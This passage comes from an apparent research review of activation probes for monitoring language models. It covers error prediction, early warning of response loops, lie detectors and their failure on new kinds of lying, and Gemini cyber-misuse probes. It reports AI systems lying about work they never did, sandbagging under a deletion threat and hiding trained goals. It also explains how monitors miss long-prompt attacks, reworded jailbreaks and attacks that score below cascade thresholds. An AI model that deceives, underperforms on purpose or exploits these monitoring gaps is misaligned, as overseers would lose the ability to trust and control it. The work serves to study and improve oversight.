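| 2,100 problems in the test language | 0.746 | 0.032 |

The change of language hurt the probes' probabilities more than their ranking. Moving from English lowered AUROC by about 0.05 but tripled ECE. That drop in AUROC is about a fifth of a same-language probe's advantage over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. For gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting, AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.603, a loss of almost half that advantage.

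The probabilities were bad partly because the models' success rates varied by language. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the test problems in English but only 15% in Swahili. The same probe score also corresponded to different success rates in different languages, so no single correction could be right for all of them. When Paganelli and colleagues fitted one Platt curve to validation data from all ten languages, ECE for Qwen3-4B fell only from 0.125 to 0.099. The probe trained on all the languages had an ECE of 0.043 without any correction.

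This mattered when they used the predictions to choose a model for each problem, trading predicted success against cost. Always using the strongest model solved 85.9% of the problems. With the settings that gave the most success on validation data, choosing models with the English-trained predictors solved 80.8%, compared with 85.0% for recalibrated predictors and 86.6% for multilingual ones. Recalibration didn't change how each predictor ranked the problems, so the gain from recalibration came entirely from making the probabilities more comparable between models.

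### Clues that don't require activations

Before crediting a probe with detecting errors, a team should check how well simpler signals predict them on the same data. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. On new arguments, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probes. The small models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without looking at activations.

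Those labels came from keyword matching, which partly measures how an answer looks. When two language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features then outscored the probe, 0.947 to 0.818. A bad labelling rule can therefore make a probe look useful, even on new data if the same rule labels that data.

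A probe can also seem to predict errors when it is only detecting hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic problems. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote).

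On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the token-confidence baseline, which then did about as well as the probe. Activations improved on this stronger baseline by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm the gain.

Comparing two responses to the same question removes question difficulty as an explanation. In 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. It had therefore learned something besides difficulty, though 73 pairs are too few to estimate that rate very precisely. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the information.

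Two mistakes in Kirin's earlier tests would be easy to repeat:

- The earlier probe read everything up to the line headed "final answer". But 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one.
- The responses had a limit of 224 tokens. On school maths problems, 61% of answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94% of the responses that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the original "errors" were simply unfinished, and a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict long responses.

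### The model's own yes or no

Among the baselines that need little compute, the hardest to beat is the probability of "yes" when the model judges a proposed answer, a method Kadavath and colleagues studied in detail. In the medical tests, the probes beat it by 0.05 and 0.04 in AUROC on the two smaller models but were level with it on the two larger ones. Its AUROC also fell less when the writing style changed, by 0.063 compared with 0.095 for the probes. The probes save little compute over this method. Mishra and colleagues point out that a probe needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer, but that pass also computes the probability of "yes" as the first word of the answer.

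Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is a weaker baseline. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this mostly did little better than always predicting the more common outcome. One exception was Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, where asking after the model had answered gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the best classifier on its activations.

Researchers disagree about how much more a model's activations reveal than its output. Villuri and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2025), who scored answers to factual questions using each and measured a 40% relative gap in favour of activations. Villuri and colleagues argue, however, that most such gaps come from a badly placed threshold in the model's output.

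In their main experiment, a model saw some premises and a conclusion and had to say whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 cases. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the model's raw scores still contained useful information. Define the margin as

m = raw score for "yes" − raw score for "no".

The model answers "yes" when its margin, m, is above 0. Its margins were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it always answered "yes". But the margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and accuracy rose to 81% when Villuri and colleagues replaced 0 with a threshold fitted on other kinds of argument. A monitor with a fixed threshold has the same problem when all its scores shift by a constant.

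| Model | Accuracy as answered | With fitted threshold | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

(The 8B model's answers suffered from a different problem, since 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output contains nearly everything the probe finds. This fairly describes the AUROC gap for the larger models, but even a small gap can matter. For Qwen3-8B, the probe almost halves the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 2.0% with the margin to 1.1%, which might help a monitor that can raise very few false alarms. The probe also did clearly better, at 0.704 against 0.587, on a separate task about following short paths through a grid, where Qwen3-0.6B could only partly work out the answer.

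The probe's score reflects more than logical checking, however. For Qwen3-0.6B, a probe that saw the conclusion without the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817. Many false conclusions contained an added negation that made them sound less plausible.

These results don't settle the dispute, because Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They didn't test the factual questions on which Gekhman and colleagues found the large gap. On the medical questions, which are closer to those, the probes had no clear advantage with the larger models. A team can find out which signal works better for its own task by calibrating both on the same data and comparing them on a new dataset.

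Thresholds on the model's own output also need recalibrating after a change. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold fitted on one phrasing of the question to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar average margins, but 63% to 75% if the averages differed by about two standard deviations. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked as well as fitting it and needed no labels for individual cases, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. If only 10% of a model's answers are wrong, a threshold at the median would still flag half of all its answers.

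### Detecting a failure and warning before it

A monitor that reads a response as the model writes it can detect failures very accurately but too late to prevent them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that get stuck in a repeating loop until they reach the token limit. They marked the first token of each loop so they could see whether an alarm came before or after the loop began.

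One baseline checks only length. It raises an alarm at the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every looping response reaches the limit and few healthy ones do, so the rule's AUROC is about 0.999. But the alarm always comes after the loop has used up the remaining tokens, and AUROC for whole responses doesn't measure when an alarm occurs.

To measure advance warning, De Negri and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of healthy validation responses. They then ran the monitor on new responses and compared the time of its first alarm with the start of the loop. The table shows the results for probes on three models' own activations. The comparison with random alarms is needed because some alarms will come before the loop by luck, especially when it starts late.

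| Model | First alarm before onset | Random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

(The percentages cover only loops that raised an alarm, which for the probes was nearly all of them.)

All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99, even though the Mistral probe was mainly useful for detection. AUROC also helped little in choosing a layer. On Apertus, it was above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A team that needs warnings should therefore choose its probe by how well it warns rather than by AUROC.

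The probes' apparent ability to predict loops in advance may partly reflect response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually started after the point where a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flagged healthy responses more often as those responses got longer. The measured lead time also depends on how onset is defined. De Negri and colleagues define it as the start of the first cycle, before any text has repeated, and a later onset would increase the measured lead time of every alarm.

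They also tested the probes on prompts from two sources kept out of training and calibration. The thresholds still kept false alarms below 1% of healthy responses, and the probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop. But the first alarm now came before the loop began in only 20% of flagged loops for Llama and 12% for Mistral. A team that checked only false alarms and detections would have concluded that both probes still worked well, although Llama's had lost most of its ability to warn of loops in advance.

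## Testing deception detectors on new kinds of lying

An answer key can show that a model's answer is wrong, but not that the model lied. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and nobody can look up what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but the fine-tuning may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex.

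Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on the narrower category of strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, so it doesn't qualify. A dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. One way to test whether the dog is responding to its owner's beliefs is to see if it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, researchers can change what a language model's prompt implies about the listener and see whether the answer changes too.

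### Where the examples come from

Researchers often ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and label the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. This assumes that the pressure did not change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. A prompt that asked Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake rather than a lie.

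Each source of examples leaves something unproven.

| Source | Example | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | A system prompt tells the model to give false answers | That a detector responds to the lie and not to the instruction |
| Role-play | The model plays a guard who has to hide a security breach | That the model is trying to mislead anyone outside the story |
| Lies trained into a model | Fine-tuning teaches a model to deny knowing the user's gender | That the model holds the hidden belief and isn't just repeating a learned denial |
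| Lies without an instruction to lie | An agent reports deleting emails that it never deleted | That the model knew the statement was false |

The guard prompt comes from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it with stage directions about its rigid posture and unreadable face, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Models sometimes state an intention to deceive in their written reasoning, which shows that they aren't just writing fiction. But if researchers count only those cases as deception, they will label a response honest whenever a model deceives without writing down its intention, and they won't learn whether a detector can find such cases.

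Label errors limit how high any detector can score. Cooney and colleagues audited a dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, where a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie. A language model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If all of those responses were honest, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the labelled lies, and its measured AUROC would be 0.83.

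### The first probes and their comparison data

Many later tests build on the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains how to train such a probe. Each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after a system prompt asking for honesty and once after one asking for dishonesty. The researchers supply the statement instead of having the model generate it. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. Its input excludes the last five tokens, so the probe can't succeed by checking whether the statement is true. For example, the input might include the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the next word, which could be "largest" or "smallest".

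Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on scenarios that looked quite different. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Other tests used role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes reportedly caught at least 95% of deceptive responses.

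The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat. An honest trading bot under questioning talks about secrets and rules, just as a deceptive one does, and may score higher than a model giving out recipes. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for ordinary chat, 1.5 for honest answers in the test scenarios and 4 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the chat and 95% of the deceptive answers, but also 20% of the honest answers in the same scenarios. Raising the threshold to 3.83 would cut that 20% to 1%, but the true positive rate (TPR) would fall to 57%. An operator who plans to use a detector on tense negotiations therefore needs to include honest answers from tense negotiations in the calibration set.

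The published figure also depended on an apparent mistake in the code. The probe scores a whole response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be based on the average scores of the chat responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the TPR on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

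### Lies that score as honest

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on several kinds of lying. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). Detectors like Goldowsky-Dill's performed close to chance in many of its settings.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained new probes and tested them on four of the datasets. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table gives AUROC for logistic probes at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column gives results for probes that were trained on half of each test dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

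| What the model lies about | Layer 20% of the way through | Layer 66% of the way through | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

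The result in the last row is worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.13 means that 87% of the time, an honest answer gets a higher deception score than a lie. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but an operator would need labelled lies of this kind to know to do this. Four other types of probe, including one that used interactions between activations, had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, the logistic probe's AUROC was 0.35.

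Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to associate cautious replies with honesty. In this dataset, the honest response admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie sounds like a cautious assistant declining to help, so such a probe would produce the same wrong ranking, rating the lie as more honest.

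### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they fine-tuned 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some hide the user's gender, some deliberately fail maths questions, and others have habits such as inventing citations. Each of the 13 mentions its secret in its reasoning but denies it when asked.

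Cooney and colleagues checked that the beliefs were more than a learned denial by using tasks in which the secret was relevant but nobody asked about it. For example, they asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery". French spells the past participle differently for a woman, so a model that believes the user is female should write *allée* instead of *allé*. On tasks like this, the gender models based on one version of Qwen used the trained belief 60% of the time, and those based on the other used it 78% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

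The next table compares three detectors on instructed lies and on these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill's | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
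| Token probabilities for 50 unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, even though its balanced accuracy was near chance. All three thresholds were chosen to flag 1% of ordinary chat. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.54 at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), but 0.68 at the best threshold. A good part of the apparent collapse could therefore come from where the threshold was set.

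A fourth detector, a language model that reads the subject's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because the researchers kept only the lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues refitted the detectors to each trained model, so outdated probes can't explain the drops in performance. They also used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model keep the gender secret. The first and third detectors still did no better than chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not it comes from training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning the secret into the model seems to have weakened that probe.

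### Lies under pressure

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid artificial lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Most of these put a model under pressure without telling it to lie. In one, the system prompt threatens a chess model with deletion if its rating goes above 1,200, and the model picks a worse move and defends it. Some debate scenarios, however, did instruct the models to lie. GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of the labels.

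Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 to detect its own lies by answering whether it had lied. They trained it on half the lie types and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on new examples of the types it had trained on, but was 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types, barely better than prompting the model without any training. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve transfer.

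Detectors transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Prompting worked much better with a larger model. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B about the lies, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. An operator with access to a strong model should probably try this before training a detector.

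### Agents that misreport their work

For agents, researchers can avoid part of the labelling problem by comparing what an agent tells users with logs of what it saw and did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and added a source of pressure, such as a limit on searches. A language model labelled a report deceptive if it materially misled the user about something that the log showed the agent had already observed. The label does not imply intent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The language model found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

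Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, which sounds excellent. The detection rates depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms per harmless turn | Deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 18.9% detection rate represents 7 of only 37 deceptive runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 35%. The table also reports detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of harmless runs. An operator who can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of runs would need a stricter threshold and would detect even fewer deceptive runs. Certified thresholds make this problem visible in advance.

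Gemini's activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. Such a probe can use only what is in the transcript, so it is in effect a text monitor. It might be good at spotting a report that contradicts an earlier tool output, but it can't detect anything that was in Gemini's activations and not in the transcript.

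### Why detectors fail to transfer

A detector could fail on a new kind of lie because it learned the style of its training examples, because models represent different kinds of deception differently, or because its training data wasn't varied enough. The evidence supports all three explanations to some extent.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised it to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. This is good evidence that the original probes relied on style and that training can fix the problem. However, a fix that works for new wording may not work for new reasons for lying. In the same study, probes also failed to transfer between deception datasets, and the choice of layer did not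 explain that failure.

The study also found that the probes measured more than the model's uncertainty. Removing the part of their signal that token entropy could predict changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of true and false statement. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own belief, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on another kind of lie did worse than chance on those types, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, so the kinds of lie in the study do share a direction, but training on one kind doesn't find it.

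Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such shared directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the 100 principal components of the model's activations on role-play data, the directions along which those activations vary most, and trained probes on small subsets of these components. They then tested the probes on insider trading and sandbagging.

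| Components used | False insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (all activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 that a language model judged likely to generalise | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

(The figures are AUROC. On a third test dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.)

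The scores in the bottom row are close to those of probes trained directly on the test datasets. The role-play examples therefore contained a usable signal, and the ordinary probe had given too much weight to other directions. But finding the right components required labelled lies of the new kind, which an operator facing a new kind of lie doesn't have. The language model didn't need these labels because it read descriptions of what each component responded to. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the less familiar task.

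Studies disagree on whether more varied training data helps detectors catch new kinds of lying. Moustafa and colleagues never got their best probe by training on a mix of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. When Cooney and colleagues trained on more varied instructed lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) got a much better result with far more data, using 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources.

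They labelled a statement false only if it contradicted something earlier in the transcript or, in some cases, a well-known fact. This largely avoids the question of what a particular model believes and lets researchers reuse the labels for any model. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and many tokens.

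Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed how they calculated the score. They added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, scored it once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and subtracted one probe score from the other. If an unfamiliar context adds the same amount to both scores, the subtraction removes that shift, which would otherwise make a fixed threshold unreliable.

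Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier, worse ones on the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning, and honest denials that the same monitor passed. They also report AUROC, which measures ranking, whereas the most discouraging of Cooney and colleagues' figures is balanced accuracy at a strict threshold. Even so, Cooney and colleagues' best probe AUROC was 0.75, so some of the improvement is probably real.

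Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a baseline without probing activations. They asked the same follow-up question and compared the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the transformer probe, so on these models, asking the question may have helped more than the probe did.

The probes had a clearer advantage at catching sabotage. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, agents received secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the probes were trained on the full collection. However, every smaller sample included all 28 sources, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more examples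 from that of more variety. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each 1% threshold on the test data itself, so the results show how well the scores separate the classes but not whether a threshold would carry over to new tasks.

The larger collection is encouraging and makes a purely pessimistic reading of the earlier failures hard to defend. The performance of a small linear probe trained on one kind of instructed lie is poor evidence of how well deception detectors can work.

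### Deception that nobody has observed

Safety researchers worry most about deception by a capable model with a hidden goal of its own, and nobody has a confirmed set of examples to test detectors on. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might generalise to this case. But they argue that nobody could currently show that it had, and that a company would want that evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

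Adding transcripts to a test does little to show whether a detector will work on new kinds of lying, because the relevant sample size is the number of kinds tested. Even if a detector had passed on all eight of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, and those eight were a random sample of the ways a model can hide a goal, the detector could still fail on up to 31% of those ways, at 95% confidence. But the eight are not a random sample. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can include a lie in a test only if they can confirm it, so every test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

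A detector that otherwise works can miss a hidden goal, as happened with one of the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. At a 2% FPR, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it marked the user as a free customer, even though the model gave the same denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free customers doesn't "believe" that it has the goal. If that is right, a detector that is working properly will give a low score when an auditor questions a model in the wrong context.

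They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, because AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. That explanation may be correct, but Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Whenever a detector misses a lie, researchers can propose that the model did not believe it was lying, but they have no independent way to check.

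A model can also be dangerous without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma 3 4B, both fine-tuned to be hostile in selected situations. The first was hostile in 100% of those situations and the second in 95%. A probe for deceptive intent in the model's middle layers detected the first version every time but never detected the second. It also rated the second as more honest than the original Gemma.

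None of the detectors above was built specifically to recognise manipulation of users, which can work through true but selective statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading true statements from their target. AgentDecept comes closest, with separate probes for concealing a known problem and for evasive wording. But only two of the 39 deceptive runs in its probe test involved concealment or evasion without a false claim, far too few to tell whether a probe could catch an agent that misleads its user by omission alone.

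## Production traffic and adversaries who adapt

Data for harmful-request monitors is easier to label than data for lie detectors, because a security expert can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. But live traffic includes prompts a hundred times longer than the training examples, and some users want to get past the monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes under these conditions.

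### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and predict whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. People who defend computer systems ask similar questions, such as how the attackers in a well-known breach got in, so it is hard to catch attacks without also flagging legitimate work.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately left some kinds of prompt out of training, and others out of the validation data that set the threshold.

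| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes, without coding | yes, coding only |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions, in one or several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks and new rewordings of attacks | no | no | yes |

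The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. Each was mostly code from public repositories, with a short request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

To set the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks were in the validation data, so the quantity to minimise was

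(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more attacks in every hundred for each percentage point it adds to the false positive rate (FPR). Unlike a certified threshold, the rule does not cap the FPR.

The table shows some of the results. An attention probe computes a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights. The last row gives results for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it according to written instructions.

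| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New rewordings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
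| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

No method was best on every shift. The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but twice as many of the new rewordings. It also missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training set contained only 41 such attacks.

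These rates depend heavily on the chosen weights. When the researchers cut the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but it missed 10% of the long attacks and 70% of the new rewordings.

(The overall test errors in the study, 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe, are lower than the weights and the individual rates imply. Weighting all nine test rates as described gives about 3.1% and 4.2%. The individual rates are therefore a safer guide.)

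### Averages, maxima and long prompts

The linear probe failed on long prompts because averaging dilutes a short attack. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. An attack of ten tokens could then get these scores:

| Prompt | Average | Highest token | Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them an attack | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
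| 1,000 tokens, 10 of them an attack | −0.94 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by chance | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

The average misses the attack in the longer prompt. The maximum catches it but also flags the harmless prompt because one token crosses the threshold. Such false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. This is probably why the maximum probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

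Averaging over a short moving window avoids both problems in this example. McKenzie and colleagues proposed taking the highest such average, and Kramár and colleagues later combined this method with learned attention weights, using windows of ten tokens.

Attention weights alone don't prevent dilution. If an attention probe gives each of ten attack tokens 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the attack gets 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

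Training on long prompts also fixed most of the problem for the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well on long attacks without any long training examples.

The researchers trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. Another copy was often better, but they could not identify it from the validation data, which contained no long prompts or jailbreaks. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice of copy. In simulated repeats of the selection, the rolling-window probe beat the plain attention probe over 99% of the time. It performed about as well as a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with a language model.

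A good design for long prompts isn't necessarily good for short ones. When Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets without a shift, the plain attention probe was as good as any. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested simpler probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for taking the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for averaging over them.

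The Gemini study tested monitors only on complete inputs, not on their ability to stop a harmful task partway through. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes newer probes designed to do this. One of them caught all eight harmful segments in a deployment record kept out of training, but a single record is weak evidence of how often the probe would miss harmful segments elsewhere.

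### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper threshold. Flash classifies the prompts in between.

The cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In the main results, its error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

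The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars overlap, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which makes the best result look slightly better than it would on new data.

A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe is uncertain. If a new kind of attack scores below the lower threshold, it never reaches Flash. An operator can check for such attacks by also sending Flash a small random sample of low-scoring prompts.

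### Harmless traffic also shifts

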